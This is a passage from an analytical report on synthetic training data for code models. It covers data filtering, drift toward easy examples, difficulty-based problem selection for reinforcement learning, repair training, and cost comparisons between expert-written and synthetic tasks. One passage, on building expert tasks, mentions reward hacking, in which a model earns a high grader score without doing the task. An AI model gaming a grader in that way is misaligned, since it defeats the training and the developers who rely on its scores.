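Two further experiments gave conflicting results on whether filtering training data improves the trained model. *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging* (2026) reports that filtering for correctness improved the tests in the training data but made the dataset smaller and less varied, with no significant gain for the trained model. In *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026), whose models learn to use codebases they have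 never seen, removing the filter on problems and answers lowered scores by 1.9 to 16.1 points, with the largest loss on the more complex codebases.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what the model is meant to learn. An agent can learn to search files and run tests from a failed attempt. But if an example from an unfamiliar codebase calls a function that doesn't exist, the model has no other source to correct the error. Strict checks should therefore matter most for rare languages, new software and exact answers.

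### How a loop drifts towards easy examples

Gureja and colleagues found that hard problems drop out as the number of tests grows. Any loop that succeeds more often on easy seeds also tends to lose hard problems. For example, a loop that accepts 47 percent of easy seeds and 20 percent of hard ones, which is close to ATLAS's rates, would start with 1,000 of each and keep 470 easy seeds and 200 hard ones.

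| | Easy | Hard | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Accepted examples | 470 | 200 | 30% |
| Accepted again, if the examples become new seeds | 221 | 40 | 15% |

Each pass multiplies the ratio of hard to easy examples by 0.20/0.47, or about 0.43. The last row assumes that the rates stay the same, which may not hold, but it shows why the drift is a greater danger in loops that reuse their own output. In Wu and colleagues' data, where the gap between the rates was smaller, checking reduced the share of tasks involving two codebases from 17 to 12 percent.

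The shares understate the change because the 200 hard seeds that succeed are probably the easiest of the 1,000. This isn't visible in the accepted set, because its examples are still labeled "hard".

The simplest remedy is to start with more hard seeds. Matching the 470 easy examples would take 2,350 hard seeds. If every seed costs the same to process, a hard example costs 2.35 times as much as an easy one, and more if hard seeds use more repair rounds. Discarding 270 of the easy examples would also restore the balance, but would leave only 400 examples in total.

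Gureja and colleagues instead relaxed the check and also allowed extra attempts at hard problems. Allowing extra attempts has the advantage of keeping the check equally strict. In CasualSynth, repeated attempts with feedback recovered most of the atypical cases that the large models had failed at first.

*ExecVerify* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes easy examples after checking. In each example, a model must predict how a short program behaves on a given input. A 7-billion-parameter model tries each example ten times, and the pipeline keeps only those it gets right at most three times. This cut 393,000 examples to about 119,000. Filtering this way is fairly safe here because running the program supplies the right answer. In a pipeline without such a reference, a low success rate can also mean that the example is faulty, as with VeRA's hardest questions.

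Other pipelines also keep data from seeds that fail. ATLAS turns failed programs into repair examples, and Fan and colleagues kept SkillSynth's failed runs because they show an agent diagnosing errors and trying to recover. Neither study measured what the failed attempts added to training. Wu and colleagues' result for harder tasks suggests that including whole failed runs helps little and may hurt.

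### Choosing problems by difficulty

Samaraweera and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the verified Julia or Ballerina programs from their repair loop, then used difficulty to choose problems for reinforcement learning. Their paper includes the repair limit only as a variable, without a value. It also omits the number of seeds, so the yield behind the "fewer than 1,000" accepted programs per language is unknown.

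The fine-tuning worked well for so few examples. On MultiPL-E, a benchmark of short programming problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 44.0 to 57.9 percent in Julia and from 4.4 to 56.0 percent in Ballerina. In Julia, the share of programs that failed to compile fell from 45.9 to 0.6 percent, while the share that ran but gave wrong output rose from 2.5 to 27.7 percent. The examples mainly taught the model to write valid Julia. Training on programs that merely compiled might have done the same, but the paper doesn't test this.

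In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. Tests score them, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, there is nothing to learn. Samaraweera and colleagues also discard any group in which no attempt passes every test. Counting each attempt simply as a pass or a failure with probability q of passing, the chance that a group contains both is

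1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

This is 99 percent when q is a half, 34 percent when q is 5 percent, and 8 percent when q is 1 percent. Most of the computing used on very hard problems, and on problems the model almost always solves, is therefore wasted.

The researchers predicted each problem's difficulty rating on the scale used by Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They looked for the rating at which the model's scores start to fall, and planned to use problems rated between that level and 400 points above it. The roughly 500 problems they chose had ratings up to about 1,300. For comparison, they drew 500 problems at random from those rated 800 to 2,200.

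| Julia model | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 57.9% |
| Then trained on 500 random problems | 52.2% |
| Then trained on about 500 selected problems | 68.6% |

The model trained on selected problems scored 16.4 points higher than the one trained on the same number of random problems, which did worse than the model with no reinforcement learning. The gap may be only 11.3 points, because the paper's breakdown of errors gives 63.5 percent for the final model on the same benchmark. The paper does not compare selection with training on every available problem, or with using every program that passed the repair loop.

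For the programming language Ballerina, reinforcement learning on selected problems lowered the MultiPL-E score from 56.0 to 49.7 percent but raised the score on a much harder benchmark of contest problems from 9.9 to 25.0.

Samaraweera and colleagues got better results by leaving out the hardest problems, whereas Gureja and colleagues did so by adding hard ones. The results probably differ because the solutions come from different sources. In fine-tuning, a stronger model supplies the solutions, so the student can learn even from problems far too hard for it to solve. In reinforcement learning, the student has to find the solutions itself, and it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A dataset for fine-tuning can therefore include harder problems than one for reinforcement learning, as long as someone can still check the solutions.

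### Practising repairs

Many of the loops in earlier sections save failed attempts and their corrections, in the hope that a model trained on them will get better at fixing its own mistakes. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, measured this ability in GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, on 26 C++ programming tasks.

The researchers prepared repair prompts that each target a known fault. For one task, writing a program that cleans up phone numbers, they built eight training prompts. One asks for the whole program. The other seven each give the model code with a particular defect, such as accepting area codes that start with 0, and a diagnosis. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer according to how many of twelve checks it passes.

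In the evaluation, the model attempts each task, receives the test results and gets a second round. Each version of the model has four trials on each of 26 tasks, or 104 attempts in total. The recovery rate is the share of first-round failures that the model fixes in the second round.

| Model | Solved in first round | Failures then fixed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 of 104 | 16 of 102 | 15.7% |
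| Fine-tuned on 1,117 examples | 24 of 104 | 17 of 80 | 21.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 260 examples | 38 of 104 | 10 of 66 | 15.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, ending with phone numbers | 45 of 104 | 16 of 59 | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on several tasks | 47 of 104 | 17 of 57 | 29.8% |
| Luna, a separate model for reference | 25 of 104 | 42 of 79 | 53.2% |

Training greatly improved first attempts, but the number of failures fixed afterwards rose only from 16 to 17. The share of failures fixed nearly doubled because there were fewer failures to fix. That may still be progress, since the failures that remain after training are probably on harder tasks. But the evidence is thin because the 95 percent confidence intervals for this share overlap, at 8 to 25 percent for the untrained model and 14 to 49 percent for the best trained one.

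The comparison also favours the trained models. Their prompts included information derived from the tests about the required interfaces, but the untrained model's prompts did not. For the model trained on several tasks, the researchers selected the best four trials to report, and six of its training tasks were also in the evaluation. No model was trained in the same way without the prepared repairs, so the experiment cannot show that the repairs caused any improvement in recovery.

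The clearest change was on the practised task, phone numbers. The version fine-tuned on 260 examples succeeded in the first round in one trial out of four, and the version trained on phone numbers succeeded in all four. Over the same training, success on another task rose from none to three, and on two others it fell from three to none and from three to one.

In a prepared repair, someone has already found and described the fault, whereas a model repairing its own failed attempt has to work out from the test results what went wrong.

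## What human experts charge, and how the costs compare

Examples from the loops in the earlier sections cost from under a cent for a planted software bug to about $300 for a formalized theorem. AI companies also buy training tasks from people, mostly for reinforcement learning. The sellers rarely publish their prices, so the best evidence comes from interviews.

### What labs pay for a task

In early 2026, Barber and Denain described this market in an article for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They interviewed nine people and got written answers from nine more, who worked at start-ups that build tasks, at the largest AI labs and at younger labs. Several said that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software-engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

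A task in this market resembles those that SkillSynth's agents write, with an instruction and a grader that scores the model's attempts. It also needs an environment for the model to work in. A coding task usually has its own environment, but one copy of a website or an office program can serve hundreds of tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the price of a website copy at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. A $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each.

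Two founders independently said that tasks cost four to five times as much with exclusive rights. Barber and Denain do not say whether their $200 to $2,000 range is for exclusive tasks. If it is for non-exclusive tasks, it understates what a lab would pay for tasks that no competitor has. A lab that generates its own tasks gets exclusivity at no extra cost.

Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and one researcher had seen several between $300,000 and $500,000. At the usual prices, a contract in that range buys between 150 and 2,500 tasks. SkillSynth's roughly 3,420 verified tasks cost about $93,000.

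Interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, and that the bottleneck is managing them and checking their work as the number of tasks grows. A grader has to withstand reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the task, and one founder said this takes many rounds of revision. Tasks also need to be checked for difficulty, and several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, one founder would accept the task only after a second person had solved it without seeing the solution. One researcher also worried that contractors might have language models write the tasks, in which case the lab would be paying expert prices for synthetic data.

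The sellers therefore run into the same faults as the automatic pipelines, and part of an expert task's price pays for finding them.

### What the experts earn

Pay rates are easier to find than task prices because recruiters advertise them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives rates that Bloomberg collected in October. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* calculates medians from recruiting platforms' public listings, and the medians used here are as of December 4, 2026. The lowest rate in the table comes from *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing by Mercor, one of those platforms, for people who write research questions, answers and evaluation materials.

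| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | $90 (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| Generalists | $50–$60 | Mercor |

Advertised pay for the same kind of work can vary widely between platforms. For mathematics and science, the median offer is $114 at AfterQuery and $37 at Invisible. Across ten kinds of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Actual earnings may differ from these offers, which also exclude whatever the platform charges the lab on top.

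At $90 an hour, $200 buys about two hours of expert work and $2,000 buys about 22. Tasks sold at those prices include less expert time than that, because the seller takes a margin. The $27.3 that SkillSynth spent on each verified task would buy about 18 minutes of expert work.

The wages assumed in earlier sections now look low. At $90 an hour instead of $50, the 400 hours estimated for VeRA's audit would cost $36,000 instead of $20,000. A full-time month at $90 an hour costs about $14,400, so the $100,000 cost of the agents for the combinatorics textbook would pay for seven months of expert work instead of ten.

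### The argument that cheap tasks waste compute

A lab pays for a task once, then pays for computing every time it trains on the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that the second cost is so large that saving on the first makes little sense. They calculate it in four steps:

1. In August 2025, the record of one attempt at a leading-edge training task averaged about 100,000 tokens. Attempts had been growing fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later.
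2. Grok 4, a strong model at the time, cost $15 per million output tokens. They use this price because a lab could sell the same computing to customers. One attempt then costs $7.50.
3. If the model makes 64 attempts at each task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, one training run costs $480 per task.
4. A lab uses a task in several experimental and final runs. Five runs cost $2,400.

They concluded that if a $100 task taught the model little, a lab would waste most of the $2,400 it spent on training with that task. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from tasks that programs or low-paid contractors produce in bulk.

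Mechanize, which sells such tasks, published the essay on its website. Kourabi and Patel name the company among the start-ups that supply labs, with a focus on software engineering. Mechanize gains if labs accept the argument, and the essay ends with an advertisement for engineers to build more tasks, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

The prices Barber and Denain reported about half a year later were mostly below the prediction, though the top of their range came close. They also cite the $2,400 figure as a reason to avoid cheap, low-quality tasks.

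The argument also assumes that more expensive tasks are better. Computing costs give a lab good reason to avoid bad tasks, whoever wrote them, but they do not show that expensive tasks are good. If an automatic pipeline with a strong check produced tasks as good as an expert's, the same reasoning would support using the pipeline.

### Is $2,400 too high?

A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that reinforcement learning on a hard software-engineering task takes $10 to $1,000 of computing, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's estimate uses 320 attempts (five runs of 64), which is well within that range, so the two estimates differ almost entirely in the price per attempt. At 10 cents to $1 each, 320 attempts would cost $32 to $320.

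There are good reasons to think $7.50 is too high. Many training tasks are shorter than the hardest ones, and sellers charge more for tokens than the computing costs them. If a lab's own cost were a third of the list price, an attempt of 100,000 tokens would cost 50 cents, in the middle of Redwood's range. Mechanize could reply that a lab short of chips gives up token sales to run each attempt, so the list price should be used. The right price therefore depends on whether the lab has spare computing capacity.

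The hardest tasks cost more. At the price Mechanize used, an attempt of two million tokens would cost $30, and a single run of 64 attempts would cost $1,920. One reader of the Redwood post thought its estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

The price of reaching a given level of capability is also falling fast, Epoch AI argues in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. This makes synthetic tasks cheaper to write, because a cheaper model can soon do what once took an expensive one. It has less effect on training, since a lab usually trains its newest model. Even so, Mechanize's forecast assumed that attempts would grow fivefold in a year while the price per token stayed fixed. If the price had also fallen fivefold, a run would still cost $96 per task and five runs $480.

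### When the cheap task is the better buy

Expert tasks usually cost 7 to 73 times as much as SkillSynth's $27.3. These ratios shrink once the cost of training is included, because training on either kind of task takes the same amount of computing.

Some tasks are useless for training, because they are impossible, or because their tests reward the wrong thing. If a lab trains on everything it gets, the total cost per usable task is

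(price + compute) / usable share

A synthetic task is therefore cheaper than an expert one only if

usable share of synthetic tasks / usable share of expert tasks > (27.3 + compute) / (expert price + compute)

With $2,400 of compute and a $200 expert task, the right-hand side is 2,427.3 / 2,600, or 93 percent. The table lists this threshold for several amounts of compute, including both ends of Redwood's range.

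| Compute per task | Against a $200 expert task | Against a $2,000 expert task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1.4% |
| $10 | 18% | 1.9% |
| $480 | 75% | 20% |
| $1,000 | 86% | 34% |
| $2,400 | 93% | 55% |

If training cost nothing, a lab could throw away six of every seven synthetic tasks and still save money compared with $200 expert tasks. With $2,400 of training compute per task, it saves money only if it can keep synthetic tasks at least 93 percent as often as expert tasks. Even if SkillSynth's tasks were free, that threshold would fall only to 92 percent, because nearly all the money goes on training.

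The actual usable shares are unknown. Hy3 Preview solved 62 percent of SkillSynth's tasks at least once in three attempts, which probably understates how many can be solved. A task that a model solves an average of once in 50 attempts meets the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, yet the model has only a 6 percent chance of solving it in three attempts. But some of the solved tasks may be unusable because their tests are too lax.

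Tasks written by experts also have faults. If only 69 percent of the tasks that labs buy were sound, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and SkillSynth's compute cost $2,400, then 64 percent of SkillSynth's tasks would have to be usable to compete on cost with $200 expert tasks, and 38 percent to compete with $2,000 ones.

The calculation assumes that all usable tasks are equally valuable, but they may differ in quality and difficulty. If training on a usable expert task improved the model twice as much as training on a synthetic one, the 55 percent threshold would double to 110 percent. Synthetic tasks would then be cheaper for the same improvement only if they were usable more often than expert tasks. A fair test would train the same model on each kind of task for the same total cost.

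Screening tasks before training changes the result more than lowering their price does. Suppose an audit costs a per task and finds every faulty one. Compute then goes only to usable tasks, and the cost per usable task is (price + a) / u + compute, where u is the usable share. This is less than the cost without an audit whenever

a < (1 − u) × compute

If a quarter of the tasks are faulty, as in VeRA's hardened questions, an audit saves money if it costs less than $600 per task when compute costs $2,400 per task, or less than $120 when compute costs $480. At $90 an hour, those limits cover 6 hours 40 minutes and 1 hour 20 minutes of an expert's time. Without an audit, a lab can still save some of the money by dropping any task that no attempt solves in the first run, after spending $480 on it instead of $2,400.

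### Measured machine costs against assumed human ones

Some papers claim much larger savings by comparing their pipeline's cost with an estimate of what people would have cost. The two papers below built benchmarks, so their comparisons include no training cost, which would have reduced the savings.

In *LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorted 121,048 papers by type, then read about 113,000 AI papers and listed the earlier methods that each one compares itself with. The two jobs took 498 to 919 hours on one graphics processor, which Wu and colleagues price at $228 to $491, including wear and electricity.

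PhD students did a small part of the same work at $10 an hour. Sorting a paper took them 20 to 60 seconds, and listing its comparisons took 3 to 10 minutes. At that pace, the full collection would take 6,322 to 20,850 hours and cost $63,200 to $208,500, at least 129 times the machine's cost.

The comparison understates the human cost in two ways. The researchers did pay this wage, but it is a ninth of the median advertised for mathematics and science work in the United States. At $90 an hour, the human cost would be about $570,000 to $1.9 million. The estimate also assumes one person per paper, whereas the researchers had two people independently list the comparisons in each paper and then settled their disagreements.

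It also leaves out human work that the pipeline needed. Two annotators each listed the comparisons in 150 papers, and the researchers used these lists to improve the pipeline and measure its accuracy. At 3 to 10 minutes per paper, this took 15 to 50 hours and cost $150 to $500, about the same as the total machine cost for 113,000 papers.

The model's work and the human annotators' work also differed in quality. On those 150 papers, about 8 percent of the comparisons the model listed were wrong, and it missed about 6 percent of the real ones. The human annotators agreed with each other almost completely. The model may make more errors on new papers, because the researchers tuned the pipeline on the same 150.

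*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is much vaguer about human cost. Its pipeline refreshes a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. A model writes an image search for each type of question, and another model judges the first ten results. If fewer than seven are suitable, the first model rewrites the search, for at most three rounds. Models then write a question, an answer and a plan for finding the answer in the image. Software tools carry out the plan, and a language model that cannot see the image works out an answer from their output. The pipeline keeps the question only if this answer matches the original one.

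One update produced about 5,900 questions in one to two hours for about $30, or half a cent each. Liu and colleagues compare this with "thousands to tens of thousands of dollars" and one to two months for human work. They based those human estimates on earlier papers about other datasets and did not pay anyone to write comparable questions.

The low end of that range seems too low for careful work. A total of $3,000 would be about 50 cents per question, which pays for 36 seconds at Mercor's rate of $50 an hour. The true gap could therefore be larger than the paper suggests, but the estimate is too rough to show by how much.

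People checked the results by sampling a tenth of the images for each question type, three times, and found 96.06 percent of the answers correct. This suggests that about 230 of the 5,900 answers are wrong. These checks cover roughly 1,770 questions and, at one minute each and $10 an hour, would cost about $295, ten times as much as the update. The pipeline also depends on the original benchmark, since people had designed its question types and the models copied their style.

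### Scans that still needed an expert

Hu and Sharma (2026), in *TAURUS*, studied a harder case, labelling the aorta and its branches in CT scans. Doctors use these labels to measure aneurysms, and researchers use them to train models that outline the vessels automatically, but drawing them by hand is slow.

Their system, Taurus, first labels a scan with conventional software and smaller AI models, then checks for the large errors that this step tends to make, such as an aneurysm drawn at half its size. When a check finds a likely error, Taurus shows a language model the scan with several possible corrections drawn on it, and the model picks one. Hu and Sharma compared Taurus with an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 that wrote its own labelling code for each scan, and scored both against human labels that neither system had access to.

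On 38 scans, Taurus had a median score of 0.805 and the agent 0.802, where 1 is a perfect match. Taurus cost $1.22 per scan and the agent $2.71. Both are machine costs, and the study does not compare them with what an expert would charge.

Hu and Sharma say that experts would have to review the labels before anyone trained a model on them. They tested this with an early version of Taurus, whose labels were much worse than the final ones.

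| Dataset | Model trained on early Taurus labels | Model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm outlines | 0.699 | 0.975 |
| Blood channel and calcium | 0.522 | 0.804 |

They have not tried training on the final version's labels. Its better scores make a smaller gap likely but not certain.

Experts could save time by checking only doubtful scans, if the system could pick them out. In the early version, the language model flagged scans for human review. On four of the six datasets, these flags separated failed labels from acceptable ones little better than chance. An expert who checked only the flagged scans would have missed most of the subtler failures.

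The total cost probably depends mostly on how long an expert needs to check or correct a scan, which the study did not measure. For medicine and nursing, AITraining.jobs lists median pay of $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. At those rates, five minutes of checking would cost between $3 and $15, or 2.5 to 12 times Taurus's model cost of $1.22.

### Costs that the comparisons leave out

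Most of the machine costs in this report cover little beyond model calls. For small datasets, the largest omission is the cost of building the pipeline. Hu and Sharma's $1.22 figure excludes the engineering of Taurus, the cost of running its conventional software, and the earlier agent runs that showed them what to automate. The SkillSynth figure probably omits engineering too. If one engineer spent three months on such a pipeline, at 160 hours a month and $120 an hour, the work would cost $57,600, or about $17 for each of SkillSynth's 3,420 verified tasks. With ten times as many tasks, it would add less than $2 per task.

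Reported costs can also leave out failed runs, and counting them could raise SkillSynth's cost to about $34 per task. The effect is larger when fewer candidates survive. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that reduced 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub to 21,336 usable tasks. Simple rules remove many of the candidates at almost no cost, but spending one cent on each of the 450,000 would add 21 cents to the cost of a finished task.

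Pipeline developers often don't pay the people who write the seeds. SkillSynth and FACET, for example, start from skills that people shared publicly. VeruSyn's experts wrote about 1,000 tutorial seeds in the first round, which would have cost $45,000 if the work took 500 hours at $90 an hour. The estimated cost of having a model write all 43.2 million drafts was $8,600.

Of the omitted costs, expert audits add the most per example, because their cost per example does not fall as the dataset grows unless the auditors check only a sample. Half an hour of an expert's time at $90 an hour costs $45, more than the total machine cost of a SkillSynth task.

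These omissions make the usual comparison uneven. The $200 to $2,000 that a lab pays for an expert task is a selling price that has to cover the seller's engineers, managers, checks and profit. The $27.3 is the cost of making a task, before most of those expenses. The estimates above add up to $96 per task, made up of $34 for model calls including failures, $17 for engineering and $45 for an audit. If the audit rejected a quarter of the tasks, each remaining one would cost about $128.

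The audited synthetic task still costs about a third less than a $200 expert task and a sixteenth as much as a $2,000 one. Adding $2,400 of compute to the cost of each task would reduce the saving to about 3 percent against the $200 task and 43 percent against the $2,000 task.
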